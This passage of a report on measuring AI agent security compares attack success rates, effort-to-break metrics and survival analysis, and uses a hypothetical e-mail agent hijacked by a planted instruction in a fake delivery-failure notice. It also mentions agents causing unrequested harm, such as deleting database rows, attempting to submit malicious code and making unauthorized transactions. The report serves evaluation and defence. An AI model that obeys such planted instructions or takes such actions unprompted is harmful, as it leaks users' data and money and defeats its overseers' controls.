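$M$ is a weighted average of the scores $C(u)$ in the tail, where $u$ is the percentile (written as a fraction) and $\alpha$ marks the start of the tail. The weights $\sigma(u)$ add up to 1 and increase towards the worst outcomes. With equal weights and $\alpha = 0.99$, $M$ would be the mean of the worst 1%. The system compares $M$ with a risk budget for the whole task. Risky steps use up some of the budget, so the agent has less room for risk later.

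On Llama3-70B, this reduced the success rate of instructions planted in material the agent reads from 45.5% to 14.0%. For instructions inserted directly into the request, the rate fell from 87.8% to 43.5%. These figures count successful attacks, so they don't show whether the most harmful failures became rarer or less harmful. The system may also miss rare outcomes at each step. With 20 samples, for example, an outcome with a 1% chance would fail to appear 82% of the time.

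### Putting a value on harm

Pan and colleagues combine fixed rules with an AI model's assessment to produce risk scores, which are not in dollars. The rules cover factors such as the tool the agent wants to use and whether personal data would leave the system. Other researchers grade attacks after they succeed. Han describes two proposals: *Beyond ASR* ranks successful attacks by the severity of the action they lead to, and the other replaces the attack success rate (ASR) with a measure of operational loss.

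Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10 in its study of flagged Claude Code sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. An AI model assigned the grades and rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which let Anthropic separate harm the user requested from harm the agent caused unprompted.

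Averaging severity grades would be misleading, because a 10 may be thousands of times as harmful as a 5. Reporting how often harm reaches or exceeds each grade is safer. If one agent has a lower rate than another at every grade, its expected harm is lower no matter how much worse each grade is than the one below it. Among the flagged sessions, auto mode had lower rates of unrequested harm than manual approval at every grade Anthropic tested.

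Assigning a dollar value to a failure is hard. A company whose database is deleted may lose only an hour of work if it has a good backup, but it may go out of business without one. A simulated company may have no backup policy from which to estimate the loss. The cost of a leak depends on who reads the data and what they do with it, perhaps years later. Some of the loss may fall on people who never chose to use the agent.

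Testers also have to decide whether to count harm that nearly happened. In the July 2026 incident at UK AISI, the maintainer refused the agent's malicious code, so counting only actual losses would score the attempt as zero. To count the possible loss, testers would have to guess how many people would have installed the code and what it would have done to them.

A buyer can often make a decision without answering these questions precisely. In the example of the two agents, Agent 1 has the higher mean loss if its one large failure costs more than \$4,100, so the buyer doesn't need to know whether it costs \$100,000 or \$1 million. But if plausible estimates ranged from \$1,000 to \$10,000, the buyer would need a more careful estimate of that loss, and running more tests to refine the unsafe-action rate would help much less.

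## Measures of the effort needed to break an agent

Buyers compare safes by how long they resist particular tools. For the American TL-30 rating, two testers get 30 minutes of net working time to break in, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The dealer Dean Safe says the clock runs only while the testers are using a tool on the safe, so it stops when they replace a broken drill bit. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* defines success as opening the door or making a six-square-inch hole through it. Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), testers for tougher classes may also use torches or explosives, or attack the body as well as the door.

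The measured effort depends as much on what counts as a break as on the tools used. One US government specification rates the same class of vault door at 20 man-hours against an intruder who leaves no obvious trace, but only 10 man-minutes against one who forces the door.

Testers could similarly rate an agent by the work needed to make it do something forbidden. If attackers can try without limit, nearly every agent that reads outside text will fail eventually, but some may fail after ten minutes and others after a month.

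### Effort in place of time

Engineers measure a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether security could have a similar measure. They decided that time was usually the wrong variable, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak it is. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach and $f$ is its probability density, then

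$$R(e) = P(E > e), \qquad h(e) = \frac{f(e)}{R(e)}.$$

$R(e)$ is the chance that the system has not been breached after effort $e$. The hazard $h(e)$ is the rate at which further effort produces a breach, given that none has happened yet.

With a constant hazard, an attacker's fortieth hour is as likely to produce a breach as the first. Littlewood and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the hazard is constant. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which makes the hazard fall, but they also learn from their failures, which makes it rise. Some attackers might never succeed, however much effort they put in, in which case $R$ levels off above zero and the mean effort is infinite.

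Effort is also hard to reduce to one quantity. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists the attacker's education, skill and experience as parts of it, along with resources, computer time and working hours. Time alone would be a poor measure of the effort in a bribe, for example, because a bribe takes almost no time and its chance of success depends on its size.

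Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring effort in money. The "cost to break" is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness. Rewards can establish bounds on it. If a company offers \$5,000 for a way to break a product and somebody sells it one, a criminal could presumably have bought the same attack for that price, so the cost to break is at most \$5,000. A developer can establish a lower bound by offering \$5,000 for every weakness in its own product and fixing each one until the reports stop. Schechter suggests starting with a low reward and raising it, to avoid overpaying for weaknesses that are easy to find.

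The upper limit is much more reliable than the lower one. A sale proves that somebody could find a flaw for that price, but if nobody reports one, it may be because skilled people never heard of the offer or expected more money elsewhere. The Cambridge researcher Andy Ozment used auction theory to improve Schechter's scheme and found some fundamental problems with the idea.

Flaws in AI models may also be harder to remove for good than ordinary software flaws, which a programmer can often fix by correcting a few lines. Training a model to ignore one planted instruction may leave many rewordings of it that still work, so the reports might never stop.

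### What an effort score has to state

A figure such as "20 hours to break" means little without the test conditions. The table compares a safe's rating with what an agent's testers would need to report.

| Condition | TL-30 safe | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Two | Number and experience |
| Tools | Hand tools, drills, power saws | Attack software, AI models, computing budget |
| Access | Door and front face | What they can send, see and know about the defenses |
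| Time | 30 minutes of tool use | Working hours or number of attempts |
| Reward | Not part of the rating | Wages or prizes, and the rule for paying them |
| A break | Open door or six-square-inch hole | One forbidden action, or an attack that works repeatedly |

The last row can change the result greatly. If one attempt in 200 gets an agent to take a forbidden action, testers will need about 200 attempts on average to see one. They may need far longer to find an attack that works most of the time.

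### Counting the searches that failed

Suppose that five equally skilled teams get 40 hours each to hijack an agent. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 31 hours, and two run out of time. The simplest summary is the average time of the successful teams:

$$\frac{6+15+31}{3} \approx 17 \text{ hours}.$$

The average time among successful teams, 17 hours, makes the agent look much weaker than it is because it ignores the 80 hours that the other two teams spent without result. The average would still be 17 hours if 20 teams had failed instead of two. It also depends on the deadline. With a 20-hour limit, only two teams would have succeeded, and the average would have been 10.5 hours.

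A better estimate divides all the hours worked by the number of breaks:

$$\frac{6+15+31+40+40}{3} = \frac{132}{3} = 44 \text{ hours per break}.$$

With the 20-hour limit, the same calculation gives 81 hours and two breaks, or 40.5 hours per break, so the deadline hardly changes the estimate. If the hazard is constant, the estimated mean effort is 44 hours, and half of all teams would succeed within about 30 hours. With only three breaks, however, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is wide, from roughly 15 to 210 hours.

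Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They call these cases censored, meaning the event had not happened when observation stopped, and handle them with survival analysis. In the example, the survival curve is the share of teams that have not yet broken the agent. It starts at 100% and drops to 80% at hour 6, 60% at hour 15 and 40% at hour 31, where it stays until the deadline.

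The Kaplan–Meier method extends this to teams that stop at different times. Each time a team succeeds, the method multiplies the curve by the fraction of teams searching just before then that did not succeed. If one of the unsuccessful teams had left after 20 hours, only two would have been searching at hour 31, so one success would have halved the curve from 60% to 30%. The method assumes that the team that left had the same prospects as those that stayed. If it left because it saw no way in, the curve makes the agent look weaker than it is.

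The area under the curve up to hour 40 is 26.4 hours, which is the average time a team worked before it succeeded or ran out of time. Unlike the 44 hours, this figure requires no assumption about what would happen after the deadline. The data would be the same whether the two remaining teams would have succeeded the next day or never.

The curve also distinguishes between agents with the same attack success rate. Suppose three of five teams broke a second agent after one hour each and the other two never did. The attack success rate within 40 hours is 60% for both agents, but the area for the second is only 16.6 hours.

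*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to agents whose users ask for help with harmful tasks. It measures effort by the number of attack strategies an automated tester tried, up to ten for each of 176 requests, and treats the unbroken requests as censored. Within ten strategies, the tester succeeded on about 85% of requests to Qwen3-Next and 29% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking of the five models was consistent at different numbers of strategies.

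Cutting the limit from ten strategies to five lowered the agents' average score for completing harmful tasks by only 9.4%. The chance that the next strategy works after earlier ones have failed therefore seems to fall as a search continues, partly because the easiest requests succeed early. The number of strategies is also an uneven measure of effort, since each could take up to ten turns of conversation.

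### What testers have measured so far

Most published figures on effort are for jailbreaking models rather than hijacking agents. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. Testers often look for a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on one, and over 7 hours on the other. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives two further comparisons from the same institute.

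| Comparison | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two companies' latest models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, general harmful requests versus biological ones | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a worst-case measure would give them all the same poor rating. The times show that some systems are much harder to break than others, and that one model can need several ratings because developers defend it better against some requests than others. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that, more recently, Davies' team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking tips in about six hours.

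Davies calls time to break a "pretty rough metric". In the best-known comparison, the 10-minute break used an attack that was already public, while the 7-hour break required a new one. The 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. If that took 7 hours, the two models may have been about equally hard to break from scratch.

Single searches are also very noisy. If each figure comes from one search with a constant chance of success per unit of effort, the figures for two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. The institute's wider experience makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, but a factor of 40 from two searches could easily be 10 or 200 in a larger sample.

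FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, has measured how much money it takes to break a model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against four leading models in July. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of requests in any of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about \$58 each, and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about \$278 each.

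Timm and colleagues found no jailbreak that worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and correctly reported a lower limit on the cost of breaking these models instead of calling it infinite. By the rule of three, a thousand failures imply that fewer than about one in 333 such jailbreaks would work. But the limit applies only to this kind of search, and the tests excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues also say that their dollar figures assume an attacker who already has their software, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating absolute prices.

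### Bounties and contests as budgets

A bounty program lets a developer get much more searching for attacks than its own staff could do, but someone then has to estimate how much took place. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports thousands of hours of attacks on a system of filters. The researchers estimated the hours by dividing time into equal blocks, counting the blocks in which each participant sent queries, and multiplying by the length of a block. They chose the block length that gave the best match to the hours participants reported in a survey.

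The block length matters because someone who sends one message at 9:05 and another at 9:50 counts as working for an hour with one-hour blocks, but for 20 minutes with ten-minute blocks. The researchers warn that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the filters look harder to break than they were.

AI companies now also pay for public contests to hijack agents. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes one in October with \$300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan has run 19 contests since September 2024 and paid more than \$1 million in prizes.

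Its newest contest ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, and covered 24 models. Attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts (about one in 330) against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and in 11.4% (about one in nine) against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. These rates are a crude measure of effort because they mix first discoveries with repeats of attacks that had already worked.

Prize money doesn't measure the price of a break. If the organizers divide a fixed \$300,000 among the best participants, they pay the same total whether there are ten successful attacks or ten thousand. A posted price for each new attack, as in Schechter's scheme, would be more informative.

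The number of breaks also depends on how the hours are divided among people. Littlewood and colleagues note that if the hazard is constant and the attackers are independent and similar, many small attacks are equivalent to a few large ones. Under those assumptions, 132 people working for an hour each would produce as many breaks as three teams working for 44 hours each. The 132 people would probably produce fewer if it takes a day to understand the agent, and more if success depends on one person having an unusual idea. A contest with thousands of casual participants and testing by a team that works for months are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

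### A found attack is cheap to reuse

Someone who has found a way to hijack an agent may be able to send the same text to every company that uses the agent, whereas a burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe must still drill the next one. Littlewood and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that some weaknesses allow many more breaches with little extra effort.

Let $F$ be the cost of finding an attack, $r$ the cost of each use and $N$ the number of targets the attacker reaches before the developer blocks it. The cost per target is

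$$\frac{F}{N} + r.$$

If a team costs \$100 an hour, the 44-hour search in the example costs \$4,400, which is too much for one target worth \$1,000. If the attacker can reuse the result on 1,000 targets at 10 cents per use, the total cost is \$4.50 per target. Schechter likewise says that a system that costs \$1,000 to break can protect \$100 only if the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

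This objection is serious, but testers can improve the score by reporting the cost of finding an attack, the cost of reusing it and how long the developer takes to block it. If the developer in the example blocks the attack after 50 targets, the cost per target rises to about \$88. Without this information, an effort score is useful mainly to a company worried about an attack made specially for it.

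*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how to include the reuse of a jailbreak in a forecast. It uses two curves for an attacker's chance of success over time, one with safeguards and a steeper one without. Simulated attackers start at random times and follow the curve with safeguards until somebody releases a universal jailbreak, then move to the same chance of success on the steeper curve and continue from there. For example, if attackers reach a 10% chance of success after 100 days with safeguards or 20 days without them, an attacker who is at day 100 when the jailbreak appears continues from day 20 of the steeper curve. The forecast harm therefore depends on both when the jailbreak appears and how hard the safeguards were to defeat.

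Attack reuse also complicates these measures. CAISI found that attacks that work on robust models often work on weaker ones, so the effort needed to break a weaker model can drop suddenly when someone develops an attack on a different model.

### AI lowers the price

Expert hours were a fairly stable unit of effort when only people could search for attacks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A score in expert hours will greatly overstate a system's protection if software can do in an afternoon what used to take an expert a month.

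However, some targets seem to remain hard to break even when everyone can use AI to search for flaws cheaply. Vlcek notes in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that asking a leading AI model to find a software flaw costs pennies, while brokers pay up to \$9 million for the most valuable attacks on smartphones. Those high prices may reflect what buyers expect to gain more than what the search cost. Vlcek's company also sells AI that finds and fixes flaws, so it has an interest in arguing that good searching remains valuable.

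The best reply is to measure the cost of finding an attack in dollars, include the strongest automated attacker available, and date the result. If an attack costs \$10,000 to find today and that cost halves every six months, it would cost \$625 after two years. A buyer who plans to use the same agent for that long should care more about the \$625 figure, although nobody yet has good data on how fast these costs fall.

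### Unequal and unlucky testers

In Timm and colleagues' study, the effort needed to break an agent depended heavily on who did the searching. One experienced tester put together another 500 jailbreaks by hand. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. The expert therefore needed 12 times fewer jailbreaks per success on Grok and 26 times fewer on Gemini.

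The models' ranking was much more stable across the two searches than the measured effort needed to break them. Grok was the weaker of the two in both searches, and neither search broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging for comparing models, but the evidence comes from one expert using the same building blocks as the random search.

Public contests attract people of very unequal ability. In Gray Swan's figures for 26 models, 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke at least one model, though some of the others may have given up early.

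Testers can deal with this by recording each team's skill in advance and drawing a separate survival curve for each skill group. Suppose the three successful teams in the example were experts and the other two were novices. The experts needed 52 hours for three breaks, so the right estimate for them would now be 17 hours per break. The novices worked for 80 hours without breaking the agent. If their hazard is constant, their mean time to a break is at least 27 hours, with 95% confidence. Testers could not justify these figures if they sorted the teams only after seeing who succeeded, because they would be counting bad luck as lack of skill.

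A larger study could estimate a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups succeed. Talokar and colleagues used one to compare languages, adjusting for the difficulty of each request, and testers could compare experts with novices in the same way. Under Schechter's definition, the group that matters is the one that can break the agent most cheaply.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since either a strong agent or weak testers could explain it. The supply of good testers also changes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, participants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Testing agents now requires more technical skill, and fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Agents may therefore take longer to break partly because skilled testers are scarce.

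Testers can check their own ability by including an agent with a deliberately planted weakness. If they find that weakness in two hours, another 200 hours of failed attacks on the real agent are fairly good evidence that it is hard to break. If they miss it, the 200 hours are very weak evidence. Even a good result covers only weaknesses about as easy to find as the planted one.

An older complaint about red-team exercises is that organizers improvise them, so the result shows only how easily one team broke into one system. This applies to most of the figures above, which use different definitions of a break and different units of effort. Makers of safes solved a similar problem by agreeing on the tools, the time allowed and the size of hole that counts as a break-in. Testers of agents could agree on the access, the budget and the forbidden actions, and use several teams for every agent. They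 would have to update the permitted tools far more often than makers of safes do, because a better attack program can spread within days.

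## One agent scored by each measure

A hypothetical e-mail agent reads a user's mail, answers it, forwards messages and pays invoices. Its testers wrote 200 scenarios in advance, each with a different planted instruction, and ran each one five times with the agent's filter on. Four of the 1,000 runs were unsafe, all in one scenario, where the planted instruction, in a fake delivery-failure notice, was to resend the user's last ten messages to a "recovery address" that belongs to a stranger.

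The average unsafe-action rate is 0.4%, so someone who picks one of these 200 attacks at random and tries it once has about one chance in 250 of succeeding. Luck doesn't explain the clustering, because four failures placed at random among the 1,000 runs would all fall in the same scenario only about once in 41 million times.

Scenario coverage is 0.5%, or one scenario in 200. If the testers drew the 200 at random from a larger collection, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of such scenarios in the collection is about 2.4%. This bound applies to scenarios rather than runs, and it doesn't cover kinds of attack missing from the collection.

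An attacker who knows about the delivery notice has an 80% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and, if attempts are independent, a 96% chance of succeeding within two. Calculating the two-attempt chance from the average rate would give 0.8%. The 80% comes from only five runs, so its 95% confidence interval extends down to 28%, but even at that rate the attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

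Now suppose five equally skilled teams each get 40 hours to attack the agent without seeing these results. One team finds the delivery-notice trick after 12 hours. Another finds a new attack after 30 hours, which uses a calendar invitation and works in six of ten tries. The other three teams find nothing. That is 162 hours for two breaks, or 81 hours per break. If the chance of a break per hour is constant, the confidence interval is roughly 22 to 670 hours. The new attack is probably more useful to the developer than the 81-hour figure, since none of the 200 scenarios contained it.

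The testers value a leak of private mail at \$2,000, so the mean loss is \$8 per run. This is the loss per attack for this mix of attacks, not the loss per message or per day.

Finally, the agent's payment software pays only accounts that the user has approved, whatever the agent requests. If the software works and nobody else can edit the list of approved accounts, no planted text can make the agent pay an unapproved account. This is the only result that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. It would not have stopped either of the attacks above, because both steal mail.

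### A private user

Suppose a private user receives 20,000 messages a year, two of which contain attacks. If those two resemble a random draw from the test, the expected loss is \$16 a year. If both are the delivery notice, it is \$3,200. The user can't tell which estimate is more accurate without knowing what attacks are in circulation.

Ordinary mistakes may matter more than either the average or the coverage suggests. Every run in the test contained an attack, so the results don't measure how often the agent replies to the wrong person without one. One \$10 mistake per 1,000 messages would cost \$200 a year, over 12 times the \$16.

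The 81-hour figure could mislead this user. At \$100 an hour, finding an attack costs \$8,100, so nobody would develop one for a single mailbox worth \$2,000, but the user may well receive one developed for a bigger target. The payment guarantee is more useful to someone who mainly fears having their bank account emptied.

In a public challenge Willison describes, 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from a real e-mail agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Willison still wouldn't recommend a production system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. That rule seems sensible for private users too, who can at least keep the agent away from the e-mail they would most regret losing.

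### A bank with 10,000 copies

A bank that gives the agent to 10,000 employees has to worry about the same text reaching all of them. If every copy received its own random attack from the test, about 40 would leak mail, at a cost of \$80,000, and the number would rarely exceed 60. If every copy received the same attack, 199 of the 200 possible attacks would do nothing, but the other one, the delivery notice, would make about 8,000 copies leak mail, at a cost of \$16 million.

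The mean loss is \$80,000 in both cases, so the bank can't tell them apart by the average rate or the mean loss. It can with a tail measure, because the mean loss in the worst 1% of such mailings is about \$115,000 in the first case and \$8 million in the second.

The bank has to convert the effort score before using it. Finding an attack costs about \$8,100, and sending it to 10,000 employees at 10 cents each costs another \$1,000, so the attacker pays about \$1.14 per mailbox opened. A team also has reason to spend far more than 40 hours attacking a bank. If the chance of success per hour is constant, a team with a 39% chance of success in 40 hours has a 99% chance in 400.

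The bank should also measure how quickly it can stop the agent. If it halts every copy once 100 of them have read the delivery notice, it loses about \$160,000 instead of \$16 million. The payment guarantee helps the bank even more than the private user because it protects all 10,000 copies at once. But the guarantee doesn't make the agent secure, because the agent can still leak customers' data by e-mail.

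### A regulator comparing vendors

Suppose a second vendor's agent has no unsafe runs in the same 200 scenarios. A regulator can't conclude much from the difference between 0% and 0.4%, because if the two agents were equally weak overall, a single failing scenario would be equally likely to turn up in either one's results. The upper bound on the second agent's share of failing scenarios is 1.5%, so it may fail in a scenario that wasn't tested, as the first agent did with the delivery notice.

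A regulator needs every vendor's agents to be tested on the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts and the same attacker budget. Otherwise even the ranking may be wrong, as it may be for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI tested them with GPT-Red, an AI model it built to attack its other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the average success rates for planted instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for the same three models against attacks that Gray Swan collected in a contest.

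| Model | GPT-Red, average success rate | Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The order reverses completely. The gaps in the first column are small and may be partly noise, but Luna's rate in the second column is more than twice Sol's. OpenAI also trains the models with GPT-Red, so they may have learned to resist its style of attack better than other styles.

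Outside testers such as Gray Swan can remove some of these differences by running many vendors' models on the same private benchmarks. A regulator still has to check what each table reports, because one gives the chance of a break within one attempt and another gives the mean over 25 scenarios.

### What developers published in 2026

In the spring, VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection and found that no two disclosures matched. Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser 31.5% of the time before safeguards, while OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks. OpenAI's score measures how often attacks failed, so subtracting it from 1 puts it on the same scale as Anthropic's rate. The tests still aren't comparable, because only Anthropic's used attackers who adapted.

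The table covers two later, more detailed documents, Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The OpenAI card also covers "dots", the company's always-on agents. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol to the same card on September 22 and, as with Astra, measures its resistance to planted instructions on a per-query basis.

| Test | Unit counted | Attempts | Do attacks adapt? | Safeguards | Attackers' success |
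|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks | Scenario with at least one success | 15 | No | Off | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | Attempt | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | To earlier models only | Off | 0.56% |
| Opus 5, computer use | Attempt | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Yes | Off | 0.54% |
| Opus 5, browser | Attempt | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Described as adaptive | Auto mode | 0% |
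| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | Scenario with at least one success | 15 | No | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red | Query | Not given | Attacker can revise | Not given | 0.21% |
| Dots, e-mail | Attempt | 2,638 in 100 chains | Yes | Confirmation policy | 0% |

The two Gray Swan rows are hard to compare directly because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, some of them from a later contest. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both documents. Attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's document and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5's rate is a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's is a bit under a third. This suggests Opus 5 is a harder target than Astra, but only if the change of attacks affected every model about equally.

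Anthropic publishes both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Opus 5's rates per attempt are almost the same in coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%), but the coding successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes all came from one of 14. About 15 of that scenario's 200 attempts succeeded, so an attacker who knows the scenario succeeds about 7.5% of the time, not 0.54%, and has an even chance of at least one success in nine attempts. The invented e-mail agent has the same problem in a more extreme form.

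The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on its probes for Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. This is probably noise, but a developer who published only one measure could have called the result an improvement or a setback, depending on which one they chose.

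"With safeguards" also covers more than one condition. For Opus 4.8 in the 129 browser scenarios, VentureBeat quotes a rate of 0.5% with safeguards from Anthropic's May card, and the July card gives 0.08% with auto mode. Both are reductions from the same 31.5% rate without safeguards. VentureBeat also points out that customers who build on Anthropic's programming interface get the model without these safeguards, so the 31.5% rate is more relevant to them.

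Comparisons over time have similar problems. Anthropic earlier reported a browser rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, which is not directly comparable with the Opus 4.8 rate, though the latter is four times as high. The earlier test used a different attacker, allowed 100 attempts per environment, and counted only attacks that the model encountered.

The zeros for dots are impressive, and they come from a test much like the invented one. Besides the 2,638 revised attempts, OpenAI sent dots 16,600 attack e-mails in 100 runs, mixed with about twice as many harmless ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. The 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.02% if every e-mail were an independent trial, but it is 3% if each run is one trial. The zeros alone also wouldn't reveal that OpenAI's human testers found some attacks that worked. These typically needed a lot of preparation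 and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques, and they were often hard to reproduce. OpenAI tightened its confirmation policy in response and says it is still fixing known weaknesses.

Accident rates depend on how serious a failure must be to count. OpenAI replayed 50,319 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and had the results graded for misaligned behavior. Flags of severity 3 or higher appeared in 0.083% of tasks, and flags of severity 1 or 2 appeared in 14.80%. Both rates fairly describe the same model on the same tasks, but the second is almost 180 times the first.

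OpenAI also breaks down accidents in simulated office work by type of harm, so buyers can weight each type by the losses it would cause them. Without a confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower overall accident rate than GPT-5.6 Luna (18.8% against 19.7%) but a higher rate of unauthorized transactions (38.0% against 33.5%). On these figures, a company that cares mostly about payments would prefer Luna. With the policy on, which is the default for users, the transaction rate drops to 7.4% for Sol and 5.3% for Luna.

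Google's figures are harder to use. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports that violations on an automated test of text safety fell by 3.9 percentage points compared with Gemini 3 Flash, which could mean a fall from 4% to 0.1% or from 40% to 36.1%. The test also measures what the model writes, not what an agent does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse by field, including chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity, which is not what the private user or the bank needs to know.

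Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a well-designed test for e-mail agents. An automated attacker refines an e-mail until it gets an agent to send the user's private details, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Google then measures how often the finished e-mail works across many conversations that the attacker hasn't seen. This is almost exactly what the bank needs to know, which is how many of its 10,000 copies one text would hijack. However, the post gives no rates.

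### The facts that should accompany a rate

A published rate needs at least four other facts:

1. What the testers counted. This means the forbidden outcomes, the number of failures of each kind, and the definition of an attempt, including any attempts left out.
2. The result for every scenario, such as "scenario 117: 4 of 5".
3. Where the attacks came from. Readers need to know whether the attacks adapted to this agent or an older one, how much time and access the attackers had, and whether the developer had trained the agent on similar attacks.
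4. What system the testers attacked, with its version, settings and safeguards, and whether customers get those safeguards by default.

The second fact is the most useful, because readers can calculate the average, the coverage and the rate in the weakest scenario from it. If a developer worries that it would show attackers which scenarios to target, the developer can number the scenarios instead of describing them, so that attackers don't learn what to write.

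Losses and attack frequency aren't on the list, because they differ between the private user and the bank, so each has to supply its own figures. A guarantee or a red-team result should be stated separately, along with its conditions.

The whole disclosure for the invented agent could be: "Attackers got the agent to forward private mail to a stranger in 4 of 1,000 attempts. Four of the five attempts in scenario 117 succeeded, and none did in the other 199 scenarios. We wrote the attacks in advance, did not adapt them to this agent and did not train the agent on them. We tested version 2.1 with its default settings and the filter on, as customers receive it."
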